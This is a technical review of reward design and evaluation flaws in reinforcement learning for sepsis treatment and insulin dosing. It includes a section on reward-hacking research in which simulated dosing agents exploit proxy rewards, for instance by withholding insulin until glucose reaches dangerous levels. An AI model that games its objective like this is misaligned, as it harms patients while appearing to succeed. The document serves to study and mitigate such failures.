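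Because of the cap on lactate, a sharp deterioration followed by a slow recovery scores better than no deterioration at all. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2.0 points and the four falls add 6.1, so the agent gains 4.1 points even though lactate is back where it started. Potential-based shaping rules out this kind of loop. The gain is much smaller than the 30-point gap between survival and death.

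The SOFA score also depends partly on the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that doctors score its cardiovascular part by the vasopressor dose. Under the standard scoring, a patient with low blood pressure gets 1 point without vasopressors and 3 or 4 points on norepinephrine, the most common vasopressor. Starting the drug therefore lowers the agent's reward by up to 0.375 points in Raghu and colleagues' version and up to 3 in the 2022 version, even if it saves the patient's life.

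A more general objection to intermediate rewards is that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can make long-term survival worse. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, after critics asked why the AI Clinician ignored blood pressure. They also replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

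### A penalty for sudden dose changes

Rewards based on survival or organ failure scores don't directly penalize sudden dose changes. Norepinephrine has a half-life of a few minutes at most, so stopping it suddenly can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden large dose can disturb the heart's rhythm. Jia and colleagues trained an agent with Raghu and colleagues' reward, modified to use 90-day mortality, and checked how often its recommended vasopressor dose jumped between zero and the highest level, which had a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

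They then made two changes. They added the difference from the previous dose to the state, and they added a term to the training loss, the error that the network minimises:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

| 2,160 test patients | Doctors | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a maximal jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
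| Estimated return | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified agent made far fewer maximal jumps, though still three times as many as the doctors. It also recommended vasopressors much less often, although the term does not directly discourage their use. Its estimated advantage over the doctors shrank by about three quarters, but patients would be worse off only if the original advantage was real.

A jump from the lowest nonzero dose, 0.04, to the highest is a change of 0.746, just under the 0.75 at which the penalty starts. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty by giving a token dose for one step first. The study does not report jumps of that size, and it does not test the penalty and the extra state information separately. The extra information may explain much of the improvement, because the penalty as printed gives almost no indication of how to adjust the network during training. The recommended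 dose moves in steps, so a tiny adjustment to the network usually leaves it unchanged.

A later project by York and Imperial College London added safety penalties to the reward. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards in sepsis treatment. According to University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two of the researchers, the hazards involve extreme under- or overdosing of fluids or vasopressors, such as giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much. After retraining with penalties for these hazards, the agent made fewer unsafe recommendations than either the doctors or the original AI Clinician, with good expected survival.

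That result is encouraging but partly follows from the design, since the researchers evaluated the agent on the behaviour they had penalised. The definitions are also open to dispute. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that sepsis treatment has no ground truth and that an unusually high or low dose may be right for some patients.

Other reward settings can weaken a safety penalty. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model with Raghu and colleagues' reward form, ±15 for the outcome and −10 for violating sepsis guidelines, then divides the total by ten and clips it to between −2 and 2. Ignoring the small intermediate rewards, a violation lowers the reward by 1 if the patient survives but by only 0.5 if the patient dies, because the total of −2.5 is clipped to −2.

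### Rewards that favour staying the same

Xu and colleagues tested whether hand-made intermediate rewards track patient outcomes. They added up the rewards in each recorded stay for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, and plotted the totals against mortality. With a good reward, mortality should fall steadily as the total rises. Mortality showed no such clear decline with the hand-made rewards. They also concluded that agents can collect these rewards by keeping a patient stable without making the patient better.

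Their alternative, medR, has a language model select the important measurements and write a reward of the form

R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (intensity of treatment)

The potential Φ is a health score multiplied by a factor that decays over time, so old measurements count for less. If a patient's health stays the same, the potential shrinks a little each hour, so the agent loses points by waiting.

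The arithmetic does not quite support the claim by Xu and colleagues that this forces the agent to stabilise patients early. Differences in potential cancel over an episode, and medR has no separate reward for survival, so apart from treatment costs, the return depends on the patient's first state, last state and the time at which the record ends. The decay favours a record that ends sooner, but the agent earns the same return for a patient who recovers on the first day as for one who recovers on the third, if both records end at the same hour with the same readings.

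This could bring back the incentive to end an episode. Suppose the potential is a health score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a decay factor that falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 72 hours. A patient who dies at hour 12 with a last score of 0.3 has a final potential of 0.25, which is higher than the 0.15 for a patient who goes home at hour 60 with a score of 0.9. This result depends on how the language model writes the health score, and negative scores for very sick patients would change it. A terminal penalty for death would be a more dependable fix.

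In the recorded sepsis data, medR's totals correlated fairly well (0.68) with Xu and colleagues' measure of a good outcome, which combines survival with the share of time that SOFA stays close to its level on admission. As printed, the measure gives credit when a patient stays the same but not when their organs recover, which is an odd way to evaluate a method meant to discourage staying the same.

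### Can records show that a policy is better?

Since nobody has given patients the recommended doses, researchers estimate a policy's return from the same kind of records it learned from. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The AI Clinician study used weighted importance sampling, which averages the outcomes of recorded patients and gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to dose as the new policy would. At each step, the method multiplies a patient's weight by

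(probability that the new policy gives this dose) / (probability that doctors give it)

For the test, the AI policy followed its own recommendation 99% of the time. If doctors choose the recommended dose 30% of the time, each agreement multiplies a patient's weight in the estimate by 3.3 and each disagreement multiplies it by about 0.014, so a single disagreement makes the patient count about 230 times less than an agreement would. The average record had about 14 steps, and if agreement were independent from step to step, about one patient in 20 million would match at every step. In practice, agreements cluster, especially among patients who need no drugs, but the estimate can still depend on a small and unusual group.

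The results suggest that something like this happened. In a second set of 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI policy. The reward for survival is about 87 points after discounting over 14 steps, so 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. An estimate of 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. An improvement that large from adjusting fluids and vasopressors is very hard to believe, because the same paper describes a decade or more of failed attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments.

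Critics of the AI Clinician also found that under this method, a policy of never giving any drug usually scored better than the doctors. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards every patient who received a drug. They argued that the AI policy does not benefit from this, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That answers the charge that the agent had simply learned not to treat, but a high score from a method that can rank no treatment above real treatment is not enough to establish that another policy is better.

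Both sepsis groups also report that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the agent's recommendations. Confounding can also produce this pattern, because the patients furthest from a moderate recommendation include those on very high doses, who are the sickest. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern for their original and modified agents, although one recommended vasopressors 38% of the time and the other 24%, so the pattern is little help in choosing between them.

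In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that their policy could lower hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, the group warned that its estimates of the policy's value may be unreliable. That policy always picks a single dose, so importance weights drop to zero as soon as a doctor chooses a different one, and the estimate then relies mostly on the model's own predictions.

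The medR scores have a further weakness because they depend on a separate reward used for evaluation. Xu and colleagues graded every policy with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Hand-made intermediate | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
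| Survival and intermediate | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

For sepsis, medR's improvement over doctors is 77% and the hand-made intermediate reward's is 76%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For dialysis, the intervals are too wide to rank the rewards. Ventilation is the only task with a clear gain over the hand-made rewards. Every reward written or assigned by a language model beat every hand-made one on that task, which may be because those rewards are better or because they resemble the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the grading.

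A large stroke study shows how an apparent benefit can come from the reward itself. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested five families of offline algorithms and 14 reward designs on 44,894 patients who needed drugs to prevent further clots. Earlier studies had reported that learned policies beat doctors by 10% to 32%, but Rhee found no overall benefit. The terminal reward partly reflected how severe the stroke had been on arrival. A patient with a mild stroke tends to do well on any drug, and an algorithm can mistakenly credit the drug. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. Survival rewards in sepsis have the same problem, although how much it inflates the results is unknown.

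### What fixed time steps do to cause and effect

Most of these studies divide irregular records into equal time steps, which can obscure the order of events. In the AI Clinician, a state contains average readings over four hours, while the action is the highest vasopressor dose in the same four hours. Suppose a doctor starts norepinephrine one hour into a step. The drug works within minutes, so the average blood pressure includes nearly three hours of its effect. The algorithm treats that improved pressure as the condition the doctor was responding to.

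This *look-ahead bias* also distorts the reward. Raghu and colleagues' reward compares one step with the next, so a dose gets little or no credit for improvement that occurs within the step in which the doctor gave it. The 2018 paper acknowledges a related problem: the AI Clinician had some laboratory results before doctors could have seen them.

Shorter steps reduce the overlap. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable policies overall, though the ranking varied with the training method. Sun and Tang also had to evaluate the policies from records. Shorter steps make this harder because importance sampling multiplies together one ratio per decision, and three days of treatment contain 72 decisions at one-hour steps, compared with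 18 at four-hour steps.

Another remedy is to take the readings from the step before the dose, but this can reverse cause and effect. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, published in November 2026, examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions for cases in which a high or low glucose reading led a nurse or doctor to change the dose. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same four-hour step about 94% of the time. When they do, the processed record pairs the new dose with the previous step's glucose, and the reading that prompted the change appears to be its result. More than 70% of the pairs were reversed in this way, even with one-hour steps.

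Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Glucose values of 50, 180, 160 and 130 average 130, which looks ideal. If the designer computes the reward from the average, the agent receives no penalty for the reading of 50. But if the designer adds up the rewards for the individual readings, the agent receives a penalty in a state that looks healthy.

To measure the harm, the researchers ran a trial on virtual diabetes patients. They generated records by having a competent but imperfect agent treat the patients at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They then trained three offline algorithms on the original records and on versions resampled to ten-minute, two-hour and four-hour steps, with 50 training runs for each combination, and tested the resulting agents on new virtual patients. Every algorithm trained on four-hour steps did worse than the agent that had produced the records,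 and up to 60% worse than with the original timing. When an algorithm that copied recorded doses was trained on two- or four-hour steps, almost every episode ended early with glucose at an extreme level.

The researchers' offline evaluation did not detect this. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict a policy's return from the records. Its predictions were fairly accurate with the original timing, but with two- and four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the agents achieved. Rhee's checklist includes confirming results with this method, and Rhee notes that three highly cited papers do not report doing so. The method is a useful check, but it cannot detect errors already in the records.

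The damage may be smaller in other settings than in the trial. The trial's decision times were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the researchers never tested the four-hour agents on a four-hour schedule. But hospital staff do not follow such a schedule. The researchers also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Of these, 43 resampled their data, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical records, and three tested their policies in patients.

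## Can an agent score well and still harm the patient?

A dosing agent can fail even when the simulator is accurate and training works as intended, because the reward may measure the wrong thing. The reward an agent optimises is called the *proxy reward*, to distinguish it from the outcome the designer cares about. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that makes the real outcome worse. For example, an agent might overdose a patient to escape further penalties.

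AI alignment researchers have used insulin dosing as a test case for reward hacking since 2022. In the version most of them now use, the proxy reward measures spending on insulin and hospital visits, while the "true" reward is a health risk score that the agent never receives.

### The original test

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic lockdowns, an Atari game and insulin dosing. For insulin, they used the simulator and five-minute decisions of Fox and colleagues but swapped the two rewards, so the agent learned from a health risk score and the true reward was the cost of treatment. They reasoned that a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest one. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low glucose at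 $1,350.

The researchers then trained neural networks of different sizes, expecting larger ones to be better at exploiting a flawed reward. In the insulin task, larger networks further reduced the risk of low glucose, but they also gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. Avoiding one visit saves about as much money as 4,200 units of insulin cost, so the larger networks must have prevented fewer than one visit per 4,200 extra units.

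In some of the other tasks, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. For instance, a traffic agent rewarded for average speed learned to stop a car from joining the motorway. Pan and colleagues found no such drop for insulin. Their insulin result is also weak evidence of harm to patients, since the larger networks made low glucose less likely but raised the cost of treatment.

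### When a correlation breaks down

Pan and colleagues also found that hacking can occur when the proxy and the true reward are strongly correlated. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition on this observation. It starts from a *base policy*, an existing and reasonable way of doing the task. For insulin, this was a network trained to imitate a PID controller. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and doses that occur under the base policy:

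average of [(proxy − its mean)/σ_proxy] × [(true − its mean)/σ_true] = r, with r above 0

Here the σ's are standard deviations. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition therefore excludes rewards that never made sense and policies that are merely mediocre.

Laidlaw and colleagues used cost as the proxy reward and health risk as the true reward. Cost meets their definition of a proxy, probably because low glucose raises both the expected hospital bill and the risk score. But once an agent has eliminated low glucose, insulin is the only cost left, and the agent can use less of it by letting glucose rise. If the cost includes hospital visits only for low glucose, as in the 2022 calculation, high glucose adds nothing to the total.

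The table gives the total risk score per episode, where lower is better. The averages assume that every episode ran for its full 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

| Policy | Total risk score | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 72,600 | 12.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | 599,000 | 104 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual doses | 73,400 | 12.7 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual states and doses | 47,600 | 8.3 |
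| Trained on the risk score itself | 43,400 | 7.5 |

The agent trained on cost alone did more than eight times as badly as the controller it started from. An average of 104 on the Magni scale corresponds to a steady glucose of roughly 600 mg/dL, which would be a medical emergency.

The remedy in the fourth row is to optimise the proxy while penalising the agent for straying from the situations the base policy produces. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, with both improvements measured in standard deviations,

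true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The χ² term measures how unusual the new policy's states and doses are under the base policy. Each state-dose pair has a ratio, its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's steps, minus 1. If a new policy keeps a patient above 300 mg/dL 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the base policy, and is otherwise similar, χ² is about 9.8. With a correlation of 0.9, the proxy must then improve by nearly 1.4 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in health. If the new policy reaches states that never occur under the base policy, the formula gives no guarantee.

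Penalising unusual doses alone did not help, as the third row shows. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, but the shortfall accumulates until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

The result in the fourth row depends on choosing the right strength for the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths with this method, and three beat the base policy. The weakest gave a total of 164,000, and the strongest gave 113,300. The researchers picked the best strength using the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice.

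### Repairing the proxy with comparisons

If the proxy is wrong, another option is to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy + correction

The method trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, and collects judgments of which of two runs is better. It uses these judgments to fit a correction to the proxy reward, then repeats the process. Where the proxy ranked a pair of runs correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. Where the proxy ranked them wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one, on the assumption that flawed rewards are usually too high.

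That assumption fails for insulin, because the cost proxy penalises good treatment for being expensive. The method still did better on the insulin task than every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and applying the penalty for unusual states. It was already well ahead after two rounds of corrections. This may be because the method relaxes its assumption over time.

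However, a program, not clinicians, generated the comparisons from the true reward, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged that collecting enough expert opinions would cost too much. Each comparison covered two complete 20-day runs. Clinicians can judge traces of about that length, as the rankings behind the Glycemia Risk Index show, but they disagree with one another, and their judgments may not follow any formula.

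The repaired reward was still a proxy. When the researchers trained agents on it for longer than they had during the repair, results eventually got worse in the insulin task, but not in the traffic and pandemic tasks. A designer using this method for insulin would therefore need an independent way to decide when to stop training, much as Fox and colleagues needed a rule for choosing which checkpoint to keep.

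### Preparing for the worst plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't try to find the true reward. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They derived a formula for that worst case, so the algorithm does not have to search for it. What the agent ends up maximising is

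r × (average proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (average proxy reward)²)

with the proxy rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. This is close to the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues, with a different penalty.

The new method's total health risk score was 48,200, only slightly below the earlier method's 49,700. The reference policy scored 79,700. The new and earlier methods both use a second network to estimate how unusual a situation is. Training that network for longer was enough to lower the earlier method's score to 48,300, but it raised the computing time from about 7 hours to 37.

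The gain was much larger in the worst case. With r at 0.9, the earlier method scored −255 under the least favourable reward and the new one scored −1.71. Scores are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy, which scores 0 by construction. So even the new method doesn't guarantee that patients do at least as well as under the reference policy, but it limits how much worse off they could be.

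The guarantee depends on r, which the designer doesn't know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values and chose the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.9, the highest they tried. But they calculated each score using the same r as in training, and a higher r leaves fewer possible rewards to guard against, so this procedure tends to select high values, which place more trust in the proxy. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee no longer holds. Trusting the proxy less also led to poor results in the insulin task, where every policy trained with r at 0.6 or below had a worse risk score than the reference policy. The best risk score, 33,300, came at 0.8, but a designer without access to the true reward would not have chosen that value.

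The method also handles rare events poorly. In theory, it should keep the agent away from states that never occur under the reference policy, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. But in the insulin task, the second network flagged no such states for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may be unable to recognise rare states. In this task, those could include fatally low blood glucose.

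### Rewards written from a description

A designer can also describe the goal in words and have a reward function written from the description. For example, the cost-based description in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* equates the cost of one unit of insulin with that of about 2.5 time steps of hypoglycemia. If a step lasts five minutes, one unit costs as much as 12.5 minutes of hypoglycemia, and the 67 units adult 9 needs each day cost as much as about 14 hours of it.

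This may be a fairly accurate estimate of spending. At $0.32 a unit, one low step costs about 13 cents, so about 10,500 of them equal one $1,350 emergency visit. A patient who is low 4% of the time would reach that number in two and a half years. That rate of emergency visits is believable, but it is a poor measure of how bad it is to be hypoglycemic.

The price of insulin also encourages underdosing, because giving less saves money and prevents low glucose. Unless the description also penalizes high glucose, the agent scores best by giving no insulin at all, so a reward function that follows the description perfectly can still be dangerous.

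### How an agent can exploit a target band

Few designers would train a real insulin pump to save money. A target band with a terminal penalty is a much more sensible reward, but an agent can exploit that too. For example, the final design of Viroonluecha and colleagues gives 1 point for each glucose reading in range.

The reward is flat inside the band, so a steady glucose of 178 mg/dL earns as much as a steady 110. By the standard conversion, an average of 178 corresponds to an HbA1c of about 7.8%, while the usual goal for adults is below 7%. A tiny extra term in the reward can determine where in the band the patient's glucose settles. Suppose readings at night follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and the designer adds a small penalty for insulin use. If aiming 10 mg/dL higher reduces that penalty by 0.01 points per reading, the target that maximizes reward rises from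 125 to about 153 mg/dL. Time in range is still 99.7%, so the change would not show up in the measure most studies report.

The same thing can happen at thresholds further out. Lee and colleagues' penalty for high glucose doubles only at 250 mg/dL. If a meal is going to push glucose to 300, a dose that stops the rise at 245 loses no more points per hour than one that stops it at 185, and is less likely to cause low glucose afterwards. An agent trained on this reward has a reason to leave the patient just under 250. Xu and colleagues raised a similar objection to hospital rewards that favour keeping a patient stable.

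A large terminal penalty can encourage an agent to leave glucose moderately high for long periods. Suppose a patient goes to bed at 250 mg/dL, and a correction dose would hold glucose near 140 for six hours. Under the reward of Fox and colleagues, those six hours are worth about 900 points after discounting, while a fatal low four hours after the dose would subtract about 62,000. The agent will withhold the correction if it estimates the chance of a fatal low at more than about 1.5%. The real chance after a sensible dose is far smaller, but a half-trained network can easily be wrong by that much. The terminal penalty doesn't discourage leaving the patient at 250 all night, because glucose stays far below the upper limit of 1,000. Adolescent 2, whose agent stopped giving insulin altogether, is an extreme case of the same problem.

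### A "true" reward that is also a formula

The alignment studies judge policies by the Magni score or a similar formula, whose weights are based on its designers' judgment, not on evidence about patients. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on that formula and on the base policy. A patient held constantly at 220 mg/dL would spend no time in range, yet would score about 11 per step on the Magni scale, where lower is better, compared with 12.6 for Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy. By their definition, an agent that did this would not be hacking its reward. A policy can also have a good total score despite a brief period of very low glucose, as Fox and colleagues found when choosing checkpoints.

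The researchers also designed the proxies to fail. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur without their remedy. That is reasonable for comparing remedies, but we can't tell from the results how often a carefully designed dosing reward would go wrong. The three sets of insulin results from 2024 to 2026 also aren't independent, because the later two groups reused the first group's task and much of its code.

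Better evidence that the problem arises in practice comes from researchers who were trying to write a good reward. Viroonluecha and colleagues ended up with an agent that overdosed patients, and Fox and colleagues with one that left a patient untreated. Both groups noticed because they looked at glucose readings and doses as well as returns.

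## Should dangerous states be penalised, constrained or blocked?

A penalty reduces the agent's reward for causing harm, but the agent will still cause harm whenever the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. A designer can instead set a limit on harm and let training find the size of penalty that keeps the agent within it. A third option is to block some doses so that the agent cannot give them, regardless of the reward.

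### A limit in place of a price

In a *constrained decision process*, the designer counts harm separately from reward, as a cost. The agent then has to

maximise the expected return, while keeping the expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. For insulin, the cost could be 1 for each reading below 70 mg/dL and the limit 4% of readings. Those numbers come straight from the international targets, so the designer doesn't have to translate them into an exchange rate.

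Many algorithms for such problems use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that is never negative. They train the agent to maximise

return − λ × (cost − d)

As long as λ stays fixed, this is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. But training also adjusts λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

If the cost is 120, the limit is 100 and the step size is 0.035, the multiplier λ rises by 0.7. If the cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks. These updates change how heavily cost counts against reward until the agent meets the limit.

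This helps because the right exchange rate depends on how predictable a patient's glucose is. Suppose again that readings follow a bell curve and that the agent chooses a target level and loses 1 point for each reading above 180. The table compares a fixed penalty of 2.8 points for each reading below 70 with a 4% limit on the share of such readings.

| Standard deviation (mg/dL) | Fixed penalty: below 70 | Fixed penalty: above 180 | Limit: below 70 | Limit: above 180 | Multiplier |
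|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4% | Under 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 40 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 26% | 4% | 33% | 4.2 |

For the patient with the most variable glucose, the fixed penalty allows too many lows, while the multiplier rises to 4.2 and keeps them at 4%. For the patient with the steadiest glucose, the limit does harm because the multiplier falls almost to zero and the agent allows twenty times as many lows to remove the last half a percent of highs. An agent gains nothing by reducing lows below the limit, so a designer who uses a limit should also keep a penalty for lows in the reward.

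The limit also has to suit the patient, and the international panel's limit is stricter for frail patients. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *RES-MR*, which is about choosing drugs rather than doses, that a single safety limit can be too risky for a frail patient and too restrictive for a robust one.

A cost that combines several harms also sets how much each harm counts relative to the others. Kwon and colleagues use one cost for both low and high glucose in their diabetes simulator, with a limit of 100 per one-day training episode. By their formula, each five-minute step adds 1.19 at a steady glucose of 50 mg/dL and 2.24 at a steady 300 mg/dL. If the algorithms add up the costs without discounting, an agent could hold a patient at 50 mg/dL for seven hours a day and stay within the limit.

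### When a fixed penalty cannot produce the chosen risk

Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why a fixed penalty may fail when the designer accepts some risk. An agent can stay where it is, which is safe and earns nothing, or take a risky action that earns one point and leads to failure. It takes the risky action with probability θ. With a discount factor of 0.1, the expected reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. If the designer permits a discounted risk of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time.

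Now replace the limit with a penalty p for failure. The penalty arrives one step later than the reward, so the return is

0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p)

No penalty p makes the permitted 10% risk the only best choice. With p at 9.9, the agent maximises its return by always taking the risky action, and with p at 10.1, by never taking it. At exactly 10, the return is zero for every θ, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that takes the permitted risk.

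The best policy under a limit may have to be random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic best policy. Randomness is awkward in medicine because two patients in the same condition could, by chance, receive different doses, one of them dangerous.

The problem is less severe in dosing because there are usually options between the safe and the risky one. In the bell-curve example, a fixed penalty of 2.8 produces exactly 4% of lows, but only for a patient whose standard deviation is 40. If the permitted risk is zero, a large enough penalty is sufficient in theory, as long as some policy can avoid failure with certainty.

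Penalties have sometimes worked better than constraints in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must avoid hazards. In that benchmark, penalty methods found useful policies that satisfied the constraints, and outperformed specialised algorithms such as constrained policy optimization (CPO). This may be because a fixed penalty gives the agent a stable problem to learn, while a multiplier keeps changing the reward during training. The result may not carry over to insulin, where the harm from a dose can take hours to appear.

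### Making dangerous doses harder to give

The mapping from a network's output to a dose can prevent accidents without changing the reward. In Fox and colleagues' design, the network produces a number between −1 and 1. Every negative number means no insulin, so half of the agent's possible outputs stop the pump. Positive numbers scale up to roughly the dose for a normal meal.

To test this design, Fox and colleagues removed the "no insulin" half of the output range for one virtual child. Catastrophic failures rose from 0% to 6.6% of test runs. Before training, a network's outputs are likely to be near the middle of its range. If the new range ran evenly from zero to the maximum, an output in the middle would give half a meal's insulin every five minutes, and the network would have to learn to stay at the very end of the range to give none.

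The maximum dose also matters, because the virtual patients need between 16 and 60 units a day. When Fox and colleagues stopped scaling the dose range to each patient, the median danger score in four difficult patients rose from 9.92 to 11.23.

Both tests were small, but the first effect is larger than the terminal penalty's effect in six patients. A possible drawback of a range that favours small doses is that it makes withholding insulin easy to learn, which may partly explain why adolescent 2 went untreated.

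*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* uses a curve instead:

insulin per minute = 5 × e^(4(a − 1))

where a is the network's output, again between −1 and 1. An output of 0 gives less than 2% of the maximum, so half the range covers very small doses. The pump never quite stops, though. Even at −1 it delivers about 0.1 units an hour.

### A limiter that checks each dose

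The same system also checks doses before the pump delivers them. While the agent trains, a second network learns to predict the patient's glucose. Once its typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the system simulates 30 possible sequences of doses over the next half hour. It discards any sequence in which predicted glucose falls below 54 and gives the first dose of the best one left. (Elsewhere the paper gives the cut-offs as 70 and 250.)

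If every sequence fails the check, a fixed rule multiplies the agent's dose by

k × (g/112.5) × (g/previous g)²

where g is the current reading. The factor k is 0.8 late in the evening and 0.6 after midnight, to prevent lows during sleep. At 1 a.m., a reading of 90 after one of 100 would cut the dose to 39% of what the agent chose. Below 54, the rule stops insulin completely.

The rule can also increase a dose. If k is 1 during the day, a reading of 250 after one of 240 multiplies the dose by 2.4. The formula doesn't include insulin still active from earlier doses, so it could encourage the stacking that a safety rule should prevent.

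The forecast also covers only half an hour. Insulin's effect peaks well after that, so a dose can pass the check and still cause low blood glucose an hour later. The limiter can't protect the patient at the start of training, when the agent is most erratic, because the prediction network isn't accurate yet.

In adults, the gain of about 2.5 percentage points in time in range came from fewer highs. Time above 250 fell from 2.9% to 1.6%, but time between 54 and 70 rose slightly, from 1.3% to 1.5%, and time below 54 stayed at about 0.1%. The forecasts seem to have improved everyday dosing more than they prevented lows.

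| Virtual children | Below 54 | 54–70 | In range | Above 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard background and mealtime doses | 1.9% | 6.0% | 66% | 4.6% |
| Agent alone | 0.3% | 3.2% | 53% | 18% |
| Agent with limiter | 0.2% | 3.0% | 55% | 16% |

The paper concludes that standard treatment was significantly better for children. It did better on time in range and high glucose, but children on it had low glucose more than twice as often, and it exceeded the international limits for time below both 54 and 70 mg/dL.

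### What happens with unfamiliar patients?

An agent that meets a constraint in training may violate it when treating a patient whose body responds differently to insulin. Kwon and colleagues tested this with eight constrained algorithms on virtual children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump or type 2 without one. For each of these nine groups, they trained every algorithm on a single patient for 5 million steps, or about 47 simulated years. They then tested the policies for seven days on the nine other patients in the group, with no further training.

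They considered a policy safe if time in range was above 80% and the average Kovatchev score was below 5. The agents trained under a different constraint, the cost limit of 100.

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | In range, training patient | In range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Adjusts a multiplier | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
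| TRPO-Lag | Adjusts a multiplier | 83% | 74% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| RCPO | Adjusts a multiplier | 83% | 74% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CPO | Checks each update against the limit | 87% | 77% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | Same idea, with simpler calculations | 88% | 75% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | Updates, then moves back within the limit | 89% | 78% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| PCPO | Updates, then moves back within the limit | 37% | 39% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
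| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 85% | 75% | 4.1 | 6.1 |

Seven of the eight constrained algorithms met both thresholds on the training patient, and all seven missed both on new patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. PCPO never learned to control glucose, so its results can't be used to judge the effect of changing patients. The other seven differed little on new patients compared with the variation between training runs, so the choice of algorithm mattered much less than the change of patient.

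The experiment doesn't show whether constraints work better than penalties, because all eight agents trained with both. The penalties in their reward included the terminal penalty that grows with the time remaining. Training on a single patient is also a severe test, and an agent trained on many patients might cope better with a new one.

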